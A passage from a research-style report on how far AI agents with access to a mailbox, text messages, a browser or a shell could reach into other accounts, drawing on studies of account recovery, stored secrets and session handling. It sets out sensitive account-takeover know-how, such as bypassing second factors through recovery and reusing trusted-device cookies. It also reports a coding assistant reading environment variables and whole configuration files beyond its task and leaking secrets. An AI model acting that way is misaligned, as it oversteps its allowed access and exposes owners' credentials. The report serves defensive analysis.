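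The students made a similar mistake when Kraus and colleagues asked them to rank their mailboxes. They judged importance mostly by how often they used a mailbox and what it was for, even after being prompted to imagine a break-in. They used a second factor on only nine of the 60 mailboxes they ranked as important. Twenty-one of the 23 students had set up recovery because the provider asked them to, which may explain why so few had thought about how their accounts were linked. After drawing the map, ten students noticed something they were unhappy with, and seven said nothing in it surprised them.

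These findings make it doubtful that owners can judge an agent's transitive reach when they approve its access. They would need to remember a recovery setting they may have chosen years ago, when a different company prompted them. Hammann and colleagues point out that Google's security check does not solve this problem, because it covers only the accounts connected to Google.

The findings on second factors are probably out of date. Most people in the 2020 interviews used a second factor only where a service required it, as many banks did. By January 2023, 68 percent of the Google users surveyed by Büttner and Gruschka had a second factor, compared with about 6 percent in a 2015 study of Gmail accounts. The two samples are not really comparable, and Google began enrolling users automatically in 2021, so the increase does not necessarily mean that people had become more careful.

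Recovery addresses also became more common. In the 2015 study, 17 percent of accounts had one, compared with 80 percent of the Google users in 2023. More accounts therefore had stronger login protection, but more could also be accessed through a recovery mailbox.

### The trade-off between lockout and takeover

People do get locked out of their accounts, which is a reason not to tell everyone to remove their recovery addresses. One participant interviewed by Hammann and colleagues moved to another country, lost the old phone number and could not get into either of two mailboxes for 30 days. Another changed phones and needed two months to recover a gaming account. Recovery by email also works fairly well for rightful owners. Kraus and colleagues cite Google research in which it restored 75 percent of accounts, compared with 14 percent for secret questions.

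Büttner and Gruschka score accounts on both security and access. Adding another way into an account can never raise its security score, but it often raises its access score, which is roughly the number of things the owner would have to lose before being locked out.

Suppose someone signs in with a remembered password and a prompt on their phone, and has no recovery method. The account scores medium for security and 1 for access, because either forgetting the password or losing the phone locks the owner out. Adding a recovery mailbox that opens on a laptop raises the access score to 2, because no single loss now locks the owner out. But the security score falls to low, because an intruder can get in through the mailbox without the phone.

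The survey results fit this pattern. Most Google accounts scored low for security, mainly because of recovery addresses, and 10 of the 94 had an access score of 1. Most Apple accounts scored medium for security, and 17 of the 91 had an access score of 1. The Apple accounts were therefore harder to take over but easier to lose. This is only modest support for the trade-off, because the low score for every recovery mailbox was an assumption. A survey that checked how owners had protected those mailboxes might find a smaller gap.

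Of the 27 accounts that depended on a single item, 26 depended on the phone, so losing it could lock the owner out. Adding the same phone's number for recovery would not help much. The owner could then recover from a forgotten password but not from a lost phone, and anyone holding the unlocked phone could get in without the password. Protecting against a lost phone requires a recovery method that does not depend on that phone.

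A recovery address that the owner can't open doesn't help them after a lockout, but it may still be useful to an intruder. Providers sometimes close unused mailboxes, and an address can pass to a new owner. Replacing it with a mailbox that the owner uses and protects would improve both scores, making the account safer and easier to recover. Based on figures from Kraus and colleagues, this could apply to nearly a third of chains.

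The trade-off also depends on who the intruder is. Recovery codes printed on paper help an owner who has lost a phone, and an agent that reads mail cannot see them. However, other people in the house could use them. One interviewee disliked writing codes down for this reason, but did not suspect any relative of wanting to use them. For someone mainly worried about a mail agent, paper is a much better backup than another mailbox that the agent can read.

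Mail agents used to have no access to text messages either. Fifteen of the 20 people in the interviews could recover at least one account by text. An agent can use the recovery codes in these texts only if its owner lets it read them, and owners may be starting to do so. Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) described people using agents to organise "inboxes full of emails and texts".

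### What people let agents open

All three studies of account links predate this use of agents, so they can show which accounts someone might get into through a given mailbox, but not how many people have connected an agent to their mailbox. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have recorded both which accounts people connected to an agent and how those accounts could be recovered. The available surveys cover how many people use agents, what people say they would share, and what they worry about.

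Estimates of how many people use AI agents vary widely. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March 2026, using a panel designed to represent the population. About half had used an AI service in the past week. Of those, 9 percent had ever used a system that completed tasks autonomously, and 27 percent had used AI inside another application, such as Gemini in Gmail. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reported in November on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. In that survey, 68 percent said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week.

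Agent use may well have grown in eight months, but it is unlikely to have risen from roughly one adult in twenty to two in three. Many of SEON's respondents probably counted an ordinary chatbot as an agent. Ipsos used stricter wording and better sampling, so its figure is more reliable for spring 2026, though it is probably too low by now.

SEON also asked what people would share with an agent. Thirty-four percent would share their calendar, 15 percent financial information and 32 percent nothing. Bacudo gives no figure for email, which is unfortunate because access to email may expose the financial accounts that most respondents wanted to keep private.

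Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) got more specific answers from software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, whom they found through industry contacts and social media. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 58.9 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, and 98.1 percent were more comfortable with read-only access than with other kinds.

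That preference for read-only access makes sense for a folder of code, where the main fear is that an agent will overwrite or delete something, but read-only access offers much less protection for a mailbox that receives reset links. If people who work with software regard it as the safe choice, other users are unlikely to be more suspicious of it.

What people say they would refuse also does not reliably predict what they approve. A fifth of the respondents said they approved requests by default, and a third had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93 percent approval rate for permission requests from Claude Code, a programming agent. Most of those requests probably concern routine programming steps, so the figure does not show that people would approve access to their mail as readily.

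In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts from January to April 2026 about OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Among posts about how well the agent did its tasks, 67.7 percent described it as meeting whatever the user valued, compared with only 10.7 percent of posts about exposure to risk. People who post on Reddit are not typical users, and people are more likely to mention risk when something has gone wrong. Still, the posts suggest that at least some users worry about what they have let an agent reach, even if they cannot say how far its access extends.

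An older study shows how the missing data could be collected. In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked 432 Google users to recall when they had given outside services access to their accounts. In a follow-up, participants installed a browser extension that read Google's list of connected applications, so the researchers no longer had to rely on memory. Repeating this for agents would show which mailboxes people have actually connected to them. To estimate transitive reach, researchers would also have to ask which other accounts send reset links to those mailboxes, as Kraus and colleagues did in their lab.

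## Measurements of account recovery on live websites

Someone who controls a mailbox can use it to reset another account only if that account's service allows it. Researchers test this by opening their own accounts on popular websites, going through the recovery flow and recording what proof each site accepts. Their results show how many of the arrows in an account access graph would work in practice. However, most of the test accounts were new and nearly empty, and a company may be more careful with an account that holds ten years of photographs.

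### Resets by email

*Web password recovery* (Al Maqbali and Mitchell, 2018) reports that Bonneau and colleagues tested 138 websites and found that 92 percent used email for password recovery. The figure is more than eight years old. Some sites also ask a security question, so access to the mailbox helps at 92 percent of the tested sites but is probably sufficient at fewer.

Li and colleagues got a similar result when they examined 239 popular services in 2017 and 2019. Most of the services verified an email address or a mobile phone number, according to *Is It Really You Who Forgot the Password?* (Büttner, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024). *A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (Raponi and Di Pietro, 2019) describes the same work as treating the mailbox as a single point of failure, so whoever gets into it can also get into everything that depends on it.

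Li and colleagues also proposed a remedy in which the mail system tags recovery messages and opens them only after the user passes a second-factor check. Raponi and Di Pietro object that this would not stop someone inside the mail provider, who could bypass the check. That is true, but it matters little for agents, because a typical mail agent sees only what the provider gives it. If providers blocked agents' access tokens from reading tagged messages, an agent could sort the rest of the mailbox without seeing a reset link.

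In December 2017, Raponi and Di Pietro checked the 200 most popular websites registered in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK. They judged that almost 44 percent handled password recovery in a way that an attacker could exploit. When they checked those sites again after the EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, only a few had improved. The attacker who worried them most was a rogue mail provider, which could read, change and delete a user's mail and start a password recovery in the user's name. A compromised agent with full control of a mailbox and a browser can do the same things.

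Newer tests suggest that email access alone is still often enough to recover an account that has no second factor. In January 2023 Büttner and colleagues recovered accounts at Amazon, Dropbox, GOG (a games shop) and LinkedIn that had only a password and an email address. All four services accepted an emailed code or link, and the only other obstacle was an occasional CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Krause, Suray and colleagues (2026) studied 111 top-ranked sites between September 2024 and February 2025 in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*. Four had no separate reset page and mailed a link that opened a signed-in session.

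In *Lost & Found*, Rao, Sonkeri and colleagues (2025) tested recovery on 22 popular websites and found at least one security problem on every one. They chose sites that offered a second factor from the 200 most popular, leaving out the top 13. Some of the sites let the user skip choosing a new password after a successful recovery. If an intruder skips this step, the owner's old password still works, and the owner may have no reason to suspect anything.

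Rao and colleagues also found recovery codes or links that stayed valid for a week, and others that still worked after someone had used them. NIST limits an emailed recovery code to a single use within 24 hours. Under those rules, an agent searching old mail would find almost nothing that still worked. On a site with week-long links, it could get into the account with a reset link that the owner had requested days earlier and forgotten.

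### Codes sent by text message

An agent that can read its owner's text messages may reach further than one that can read only email. *SMS Goes Nuclear* covers 201 top-ranked services, many of them Chinese. The researchers opened test accounts and recorded what each service accepted as proof of identity and what personal details it displayed after sign-in. In the resulting graph, an arrow leads from one account to another when the first displays or receives something the second accepts as proof.

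Anyone who had the owner's phone number and a texted code could get into accounts on about 74 percent of the websites and 76 percent of the mobile apps. They could get into more in one or two further steps, using information from the accounts they had already entered. Accounts on only about 4 percent of the websites and 2 percent of the apps remained inaccessible. Services were also more likely to accept a texted code alone for resetting a password than for signing in, contrary to Saxe's principle that recovery should be at least as secure as normal sign-in.

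The further steps were possible because accounts display their owners' personal information. A phone number appeared in 54 percent of web accounts and 88 percent of app accounts, and a citizen's ID number appeared in 12 percent of web accounts and 41 percent of app accounts. Unlike a reset link, an ID number never expires, and its owner can't easily change it. Some services accepted an ID number and a texted code as proof for a reset, so an agent that can only view an account page may obtain part of the proof that another company requires.

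The 74 percent does not apply to an agent that reads only mail, because that agent never sees the texted code. It also does not transfer directly to Europe or the United States. Chinese services often use the phone number as the main identifier, so the share may well be lower elsewhere. But all four mail services the team checked, including Gmail and Outlook, accepted a texted code alone. At the time of the study, an agent with permission to read texts could therefore also gain access to the user's mail and to every account that the mailbox could reset.

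Financial services had the strictest checks. The accounts that were hardest to take over required a hardware key or a biometric feature such as a fingerprint, which an agent cannot get just by reading messages.

### When the second factor is lost

A second factor protects an account only as long as the service requires it. In *We've Disabled MFA for You*, Amft, Krause and colleagues (2023) tested account recovery on 71 websites: 28 of the highest-ranked, 27 chosen at random and 16 picked for unusual features. They opened accounts in August and September 2022 and turned on a second factor at each site. A week or more later, they tried to get back in without it, using the password and access to the mailbox. Where a site offered no automatic way to do this, they wrote to its support staff that they had lost a backpack with their phone and wallet.

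The researchers regained access to 37 of the 71 accounts and lost access to 30, and four companies never replied. For 26 of the 37, access to the mailbox was enough. Six accounts had used email as the second factor from the start, so the second factor had not really been lost. Excluding those six, 20 of 65 sites (31 percent) let someone with the password and access to the owner's email bypass a real second factor.

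Four sites restored access immediately, without asking anything. Ten accepted knowledge about the account, such as its creation date or the places where the owner usually signed in. Amft and colleagues point out that an intruder could find much of this in the inbox, since services tend to send a welcome message and later sign-in notices. Two business services asked the account's administrator to approve the request. The testers were the only users, so the approval request went to the same mailbox they had written from, and they approved it themselves.

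Thirteen other sites demanded documents such as a government ID, which the testers declined to send, and ten refused to make any exception. Three removed the second factor only after a waiting period of 3 to 14 days, during which they sent several warnings to the owner's mailbox. That delay is useful against an agent that can't delete the warnings.

Most of the successful requests involved a short exchange of messages from the owner's address, which a read-only agent could not have conducted. Permission to send mail is usually considered risky because an agent might leak data or embarrass its owner, but in these tests it also helped to remove second factors from other accounts.

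It is unclear whether a well-used account would be easier or harder to recover. One company let the testers back in because the account was empty and little used, so doing so seemed harmless. Others reasoned that because the account was hardly used, the customer could just open a new one. A site's line of business also didn't predict whether the testers would regain access. They got back into their accounts at half of the 42 sites that needed financial data for their main purpose.

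In *Adventures in Recovery Land*, Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues ran a similar test on a different sample of 78 popular services and apps. Amft and colleagues report that Gerlitz's team also recovered about half of its accounts. *Adventures in Recovery Land* reports that 28 of the 78 services never mentioned, when users set up a second factor, that they could lose it.

Printing recovery codes and deleting the file is worth doing, but it protects an account only if the company refuses to let people in without the codes. This advice follows from the graphs, and in the audit of seven accounts it put the code host out of reach, but the results from live websites weaken it. Amft and colleagues had saved recovery codes at 39 sites, acted as if they had lost them too, and still got back into 22 of those accounts.

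An owner also can't rely on a company's help pages to find out which kind it is. Amft and colleagues read the help pages of 1,303 sites that offered a second factor. About 38 percent told users who had lost it to contact support, 35 percent mentioned backup codes, and 25 percent gave no public information about recovery. The researchers tested recovery on 71 sites, and the help pages matched the methods offered on only nine. Nine sites also let the researchers back in after explicitly warning that they would not. A graph drawn from published policies would therefore miss some arrows and include others that don't exist.

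### Checks on the browser and address

Some services judge how suspicious a recovery request is by comparing the browser, IP address and other signs with the account's history. They then allow the request, ask for more proof or block it. Büttner and colleagues call this risk-based account recovery. They looked for it at five companies already known to assess ordinary sign-ins this way.

The researchers tested Google between October 2021 and March 2022 with four accounts, using familiar and unfamiliar browsers and IP addresses. For the other four companies, they prepared the accounts by signing in more than 20 times over about six weeks, always from the same browser and location. At the end of January 2023, they requested recovery twice for each account, once from the usual browser and once through Tor, a browser that hides the user's location and that many sites treat as suspicious.

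| Service | From the usual browser and location | From a suspicious browser or location |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Fewer or simpler proofs | Extra questions, a harder phone prompt or fewer ways to recover |
| LinkedIn | Emailed code | One to five rounds of CAPTCHA, then an emailed code |
| Amazon | Emailed code, sometimes after a CAPTCHA | Usually the same; one older account got a CAPTCHA only here |
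| GOG | CAPTCHA, then an emailed link | The same |
| Dropbox | Emailed link | The same |

Only Google asked for different proof of identity depending on whether the request came from a familiar browser. When the owner's phone was signed in to the account, a request from the usual browser sent the phone a prompt with a button to confirm. If the browser and IP address were unfamiliar, the person holding the phone had to pick the number shown on the recovery page. The difference was larger for an account with a phone number as its second factor. From a familiar browser, someone who controlled the phone could regain the account without access to the old mailbox after a 48-hour wait, during which Google notified the owner. From an unfamiliar browser, Google required access to both the phone and the mailbox.

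As an extra step, Google asked users in an unfamiliar browser for an old password, but skipping the question did not change the rest of the recovery. The results also differed from one day to the next with the same account and browser, so Google was evidently considering more than the two factors the researchers varied.

These checks probably do little to stop an agent that works in its owner's browser. Google advises locked-out users to use a device where they have signed in before and a familiar Wi-Fi network, and the agent's request already comes from a browser with the right cookies and from the home IP address. This is an inference, because people made every request in these tests, but nothing in the results suggests that a service would distinguish the owner from an agent using the owner's machine.

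The checks are more useful against an exfiltrating agent. An outsider who receives a leaked code or link usually connects from an unfamiliar browser and IP address, and Google could then require them to prove control of the phone too. An agent that runs on its maker's servers may also look unfamiliar at first. This protection could weaken if the owner regularly signs in through the agent's remote browser, because the service would start to recognize that browser.

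A CAPTCHA is the weakest of these obstacles. Büttner and colleagues rank it below questions about the account and well below a second factor, because a person can solve it by hand and researchers have built programs that solve common types. A CAPTCHA might stop a simple script from resetting thousands of accounts, but it would be unwise to rely on one to stop an agent that can see and click on a page.

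LinkedIn had a better defence, which did not depend on how risky a request looked. When an account had an authenticator app or a text message as its second factor, LinkedIn always asked for that factor after the emailed code, whichever browser the request came from. An agent that could read only email would get no further. Always requiring a second factor works as well against an agent on the owner's computer as against an outsider, as long as the agent cannot read that factor too.

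Emailed codes at sign-in also do little to stop an agent that can read the mailbox. Of the 96 sites where Krause and colleagues could change a password, 19 emailed an additional code when a sign-in looked risky, and only two sent one by text.

In July 2026, Google began letting locked-out users identify themselves with a selfie video, as The Hacker News reported under *Account security* (2026). A mail agent can't supply a live video of its owner, but the email and phone methods remain available, and under Büttner and Gruschka's scoring, an additional option can never make an account more secure. The video could still improve security indirectly, by letting owners remove a recovery address without fear of being locked out.

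### What survives a new password

An owner who suspects a break-in will usually change the password. This stops anyone who has only the old password, but the site has to end open sessions separately. Krause and colleagues examined the whole process on their 111 sites. Of these, 96 let a signed-in user change the password and 109 let a user reset a forgotten one.

| What the site did | Password change (96 sites) | Password reset (109 sites) |
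|---|---|---|
| Announced that all sessions would end | 8 | 7 |
| Announced that some sessions would end, but not the current one | 12 | 4 |
| Sent a notice that the password had changed | 62 | 64 |
| Sent no such notice | 34 | 45 |

The session figures cover only what the sites announced. Another 21 sites signed the user out without warning after a password change, and some of those may have ended every session. Other sites may have closed the remaining sessions without announcing it. The true share is therefore probably higher than 8 percent, but an owner who sees no announcement can't assume that an intruder has lost access.

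Surviving sessions can also hide an intruder's password reset from the owner. Rao and colleagues found sites where the owner stayed logged in after someone else had recovered the account, so the owner could keep browsing without knowing that the password had changed. They recommend ending all sessions after a successful recovery but not after a mere request, because otherwise anyone who knew the owner's email address could keep signing them out by requesting recovery.

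NIST requires federal services to notify the account holder of every recovery, but 41 percent of the sites in the study by Krause and colleagues sent no notice after a reset. On those sites, the owner receives no notice even when a compromised agent has read-only access and cannot delete mail.

An agent that controls the browser may be able to change the password without resetting it. Of the 96 sites, 16 did not ask for the current password before accepting a new one, although some of those may have checked the user's identity in another way. The other 80 did ask, but a password manager that fills in the current password automatically could weaken that check.

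Krause and colleagues counted sessions but not OAuth grants or API keys, which an agent may hold instead. They recommend that sites list an account's other sessions and tokens at every password update and offer to end them. Until sites do this, an owner who wants to shut out a compromised agent has to change the password and also revoke the agent's grant.

Cleaning up several accounts also takes time. The page for changing a password was two to six steps from the start, often under a heading such as "Edit Profile", and no two sites in the sample had the same process. None offered an interface for programs to change the password. Dashlane, a password manager, stopped offering automatic password changes in 2022 because sites kept altering their forms. The owner of the seven accounts would have to secure up to six of them by hand while the intruder might still be logged in.

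### What victims can see and what sites tell them

An owner first has to notice that something is wrong. Many services have pages that list recent sign-ins, devices or changes to an account. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues (2026), in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, surveyed these pages and the related notifications on 100 popular services from May 2024 to July 2025. They signed in to each account from a second device, as an intruder would, and checked what the owner would see.

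Twenty-nine of the 100 services showed the owner nothing. Of the other 71, 34 had pages the owner could check but sent no notification, so a person who rarely used the account might never find out. In total, 39 services gave too little information to tell whether a second device had been in the account. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not have triggered every kind of alert, so some services may do better when a sign-in looks more suspicious.

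Sixty-one services listed the device or location of each sign-in, and the researchers got 41 of them to display false details. X showed three active sessions when there were two, while two of its other security pages stayed empty. The researchers found this confusing, and ordinary users would probably struggle to make sense of it too.

Most of these pages are designed to reveal a strange device or a new session, but an agent in the owner's browser adds neither. If the agent opens a shop account in which the owner is already signed in, even an accurate list will still show one familiar computer. A record of account activity is more useful in this case, because the owner could at least spot an order they had not placed. Bhattacharya and colleagues found records of searches, purchases and similar activity on 28 services.

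Websites' advice to victims concentrates on the password. In *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites*, Markert, Adhikari and Das (2023) checked what the 50 most popular websites in each of 30 countries, 158 different sites in all, told users about discovering and repairing a break-in. They grouped the countries by continent and by national cybersecurity ranking, and the table gives the lowest and highest shares among the ten groups.

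| Advice or instructions | Share of sites |
|---|---|
| Reset the password | 88–92% |
| Turn on a second factor | 62–76% |
| Secure the email account | 56–62% |
| Remove third-party access | 47–60% |
| Review active sessions | 38–48% |
| Sign out of unknown sessions | 28–43% |
| Sign out everywhere | 19–29% |
| Check related accounts | 17–26% |

Markert and colleagues also report that 33 percent of the sites let users sign out of individual sessions and 27 percent let them sign out everywhere. Signing out everywhere is more disruptive, but the owner doesn't have to identify the malicious sessions. The survey by Bhattacharya and colleagues suggests that session lists are often too poor for owners to identify them.

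The most common advice in the table may do little for someone whose mail agent has been compromised. Nearly every site tells users to reset the password, but an agent that works through an OAuth grant may never have had it. Only about half explain how to remove a third party's access, which would disconnect the agent. At most about a quarter tell victims to check related accounts, where an intruder who had been reading the mailbox might already have used a reset link.

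## Measurements of tokens, cookies and keys stored where agents run

An agent with a shell or a signed-in browser may not need a reset link to get into accounts, because the machine it runs on already holds keys, tokens and cookies that open them. On a laptop, programs keep these in settings files and in the browser. On a build server, which automatically tests and packages software, they include the keys for fetching code and publishing the result. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, one file in the user's home folder contains the agent's own OAuth session and the settings for its tools. Claude Code also keeps the five latest backups of its configuration files, so a key the owner deletes from the current file may remain in a backup.

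Most figures on stored secrets come from companies that sell ways to find or protect those secrets. The figures can still be useful, but what they show depends on what each company counted.

### The credentials that agents' tools require

Agents often reach outside services through tool servers, programs that offer a tool over MCP and hold any credential it needs. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined how these servers are set up to get that credential. Skverer works for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents. The team collected 5,205 open-source projects from GitHub and had a language model read each project's README, the page that explains how to install and use it.

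About 88 percent of the servers needed a credential. Some 53 percent used an API key or a personal access token (a key that carries its creator's permissions), 8.5 percent used OAuth, and the model could not classify 26.4 percent. Even if every unclear case were OAuth, its share would be only about 35 percent, so static keys are almost certainly more common, provided that the model classified the clear cases correctly.

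The other numbers are less certain. About 30 percent of the downloaded projects turned out not to be real servers, so the percentages probably describe closer to 3,700 servers than 5,205. Skverer also thinks the model's most likely mistake is in judging whether a server needs any credential. A README can't show how much a particular user's key permits. The team tried to separate read-only tools from tools that also write, but the descriptions were not detailed enough.

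Among servers that take API keys, 79 percent read them from environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. Those values usually come from a plain-text settings file, which an agent with access to the owner's files can open. Astrix released a free program that fetches the key from a protected vault instead. This removes the file, but Skverer acknowledges that the key keeps the same permissions and lifetime.

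MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but some of the services behind its tools do not, so many tools ask the user for a long-lived key, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). Companies often share such keys between agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, cites a figure of 45.6 percent of organisations running agents on shared API keys. Turning off a compromised agent's shared key also stops every other program that uses it.

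### Secrets found and secrets that work

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports the largest count of exposed secrets. GitGuardian, which sells software that finds secrets, scans the changes programmers publish on GitHub. In 2025 it detected 28.65 million new secrets there, 34 percent more than in 2024. Configuration files for agents' tools contained 24,008 different secrets, of which 2,117, or 8.8 percent, worked when GitGuardian detected them.

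A scanner counts a secret as found when text looks like a credential. It flags some keys by their format and others by the randomness of the text and what surrounds it. It counts a secret as valid only if the service that issued it still accepts it, which the scanner tests by contacting the service.

Some of the remaining 21,891 secrets in tool configuration files may still work. Owners had presumably revoked some of them, but others cannot be tested automatically, so the 8.8 percent confirmed to work is a minimum. GitGuardian has 1.3 million secrets that it cannot test, of which it rates 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high-risk. However, it estimates that about a tenth of working secrets open nothing important, such as a test system.

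Valid secrets also vary in what they expose. According to GitGuardian, 19.2 percent of those in tool configuration files were Google API keys and 14 percent were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which typically include a password. About another third gave access to web search or page-fetching services, where a thief could run up a bill but probably not reach the owner's other accounts.

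The share of secrets that still work depends heavily on where they were stored. GitGuardian also scanned code servers and stores of packaged software that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. It found 80,000 secrets, of which about 10,000 worked. But among credentials for cloud services, 47 percent of those on code servers and 60 percent of those in packaged software worked. An agent in a build system handles this kind of software, so it may come across fewer secrets than a search of GitHub would, but a larger share of them may still work.

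An agent inside a company can also find more secrets than public code would suggest. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories (project folders that hold code and its history), compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. Among its customers, 28 percent of incidents involved secrets that appeared only outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems. Another 4 percent involved secrets in both places. A company that keeps secrets out of its code may therefore still expose keys to an agent that reads its chat.

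### Secrets that agents leave behind

Coding agents can store secrets in places that did not exist before. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the program may save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file. Apiiro, a software security company, searched public GitHub for these files in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that 1,122 of the 104,185 files Apiiro found, about 1.1 percent, held at least one secret. Counting older versions and a related file that teams share, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories. It did not test whether the secrets worked, but one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live.

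Claude Code tries to keep the file out of what the user publishes, but the protection applies only on that user's computer and does not cover a file already in the project's history. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories and found that in about half of them, a change listing Claude as a co-author had altered the file, which suggests the agent often published it.

A smaller scan by the security company Lakera found a higher rate, bdtechtalks reported in *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*. Lakera found 428 of the same settings files in about 46,500 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, contained live credentials. The two companies used different definitions and looked at different developers. Neither figure covers settings files that stay on developers' own machines, where an agent can read them just as easily.

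People also paste keys into the instruction files they write for agents. *The New .env*, by Radware, another security vendor, found that in two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a key this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware suggests this is because a person reading a setup guide can understand a placeholder, but an agent needs a working key.

GitGuardian's most quoted finding about agents is less convincing. The company reports that 3.2 percent of the changes co-written by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public changes. But it also reports a monthly peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 changes, which is inconsistent because the peak is slightly below the average for the year. By December the rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000, about the same as for people working alone. Claude Code may well have leaked secrets at a higher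 rate than people did in mid-2025, but these figures don't show that it still does.

### How long a leaked secret lasts

GitGuardian retested the secrets from 2022 that had worked when it first checked them. Nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025, and just over 64 percent in January 2026. About one in twelve of the secrets that still worked in January 2025 had stopped working a year later. At that rate, it would take nearly eight years for half of the remaining working secrets to stop working.

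These secrets had been public for years. GitGuardian emails programmers when it detects a secret in their public code, and it sent 2.5 million such emails in 2025, so many of the owners had probably received a warning. They may not have replaced the keys because doing so is laborious. The same key can be in several projects, build systems and suppliers' records, and anything the owner forgets to update will break. A key in a private file could easily stay valid even longer, since no outside scanner has flagged it.

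In half of the repositories where Apiiro found a secret in the current Claude Code file, the secret had been exposed for at least 217 days, though some of those keys may have stopped working long before. Deleting the file doesn't end the exposure, because old versions remain in the project's history and in other people's copies. Apiiro advises owners to replace the keys first and clean up afterwards.

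### What one machine holds

The best inventory of secrets on developers' machines comes from GitGuardian's analysis of those stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2 attack of November 2025 (covered in "Break-ins that spread through stolen tokens"). GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets across 6,943 machines, and at least 3,760 still worked. That is about one working secret for every two machines, though they were very unevenly spread.

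GitGuardian reports that about 30 percent of the machines held more than ten secrets and 5 percent held more than 100. Those shares imply a total of over 50,000 secrets, so the counts must include duplicates or secrets shared by several machines. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so an owner who removed a key from one file would probably leave it in several others.

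Build servers made up 59 percent of the machines. The working secrets included 1,071 GitHub account tokens, many of which would let a holder read or change code. Of these, 685 were personal access tokens, and only 104 of those were the newer kind that the owner can limit to chosen repositories.

The thieves' program did not search agents' memory folders or code editors' caches, so the true totals were probably higher. But the sample included only people who had installed an infected software package, and an ordinary office laptop may hold far fewer API keys.

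Logs from password-stealing malware cover a different group of people. This malware copies what it finds on an infected computer into a bundle, called a log, which criminals then trade. In *Tracking What Works*, Ruellan (2026) used 53,896 logs from summer 2025 to identify the bait that had tricked the victims. Ruellan works for Flare, a company that monitors criminal markets and supplied the logs. Criminals have shared more than 110 million logs in five years, though some computers may well appear more than once.

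A log can include passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, browser history and a list of the victim's files. Many victims had been looking for pirated software or cheats for games such as Roblox, so the sample leans towards home users. Ruellan's study is more useful for identifying the kinds of secrets on a computer than for estimating their number.

The malware runs on the victim's own computer, as an agent with a shell does, so a log shows roughly what such an agent could find if someone directed it to look. An agent comes across less than this in normal work. The browser history adds another risk because it shows which services the owner uses, and therefore where a found password might be worth trying.

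### Cookies that replace a second factor

Besides the session cookie, some sites set another cookie when the user ticks a box to remember the device. The next time the user signs in, the site asks for the password but not the second factor.

In *Simple But Not Secure*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined 10,000 top-ranked websites and found 910 that offered a second factor, of which 180 could remember a device. On 93 of these, a cookie alone marked the device as trusted, so someone with the password and a copy of the cookie could get past the second factor from another computer. The other 87 used or added different checks, such as the browser's characteristics or the IP address. Three sites accepted a cookie that an attacker had forged or obtained for a different account, which let the researchers bypass the second factor without the victim's cookie. Wang and colleagues reported the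 flaws and helped the sites fix them.

The difference between the 93 sites and the other 87 largely disappears for an agent in the owner's browser, because the cookie, browser and IP address are all genuine. If the browser also fills in saved passwords, the agent may be able to sign in without needing a code to any of the 180 sites where the owner has ticked the box. The other 730 sites had no such option, so a new sign-in there would normally require the second factor, but an open session would not.

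Websites can set cookies so that scripts on a page can't read them, but Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious browser extension can still read them. An agent that runs as an extension could have the same access if the browser allows it.

### What coding agents do with the secrets they can read

These counts cover credentials that an agent could read, whether or not it does. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article published on the technology site TechRadar in November 2026, described a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file it needed and read the computer's environment variables instead. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing live passwords and tokens for a personnel system.

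This evidence is thin. TechRadar tagged the article with the names of the security company NordLayer and its product AI Scout, so the story may have come from a vendor, and no original incident report appears to be public. The headline also relies on the assistant's confession, and language models can give wrong accounts of what they did and why.

In a small experiment described on a personal blog, Roleke planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded everything that the coding agents Codex and Claude Code sent to the companies that run their models. When asked to look around the code and help set it up, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. Nobody had attacked the agents. They opened configuration files to carry out the request, and the contents of those files then went to the model.

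Unless the model runs on the owner's computer, an agent sends what it reads to the model's provider, so even a read-only agent with no email or web access has one channel to the outside. The industrial security company Dragos tested whether that channel leaks. Between July and November 2026, it submitted about two million prompts to popular AI services, containing unique web addresses and canary credentials (decoys that alert their owner when someone uses them). A newsletter summary of the results, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), reports that third parties opened the addresses and used the Amazon cloud credentials.

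Dragos found evidence of break-ins at providers and of unauthorised access by companies in inference marketplaces, which pass prompts to whichever firm will run the model. BagheeraAltered does not report how often this happened or give separate results for each service, so the findings can't establish the risk of using any particular provider directly. But they undermine the assumption that a secret is safe if it is sent only to the model.

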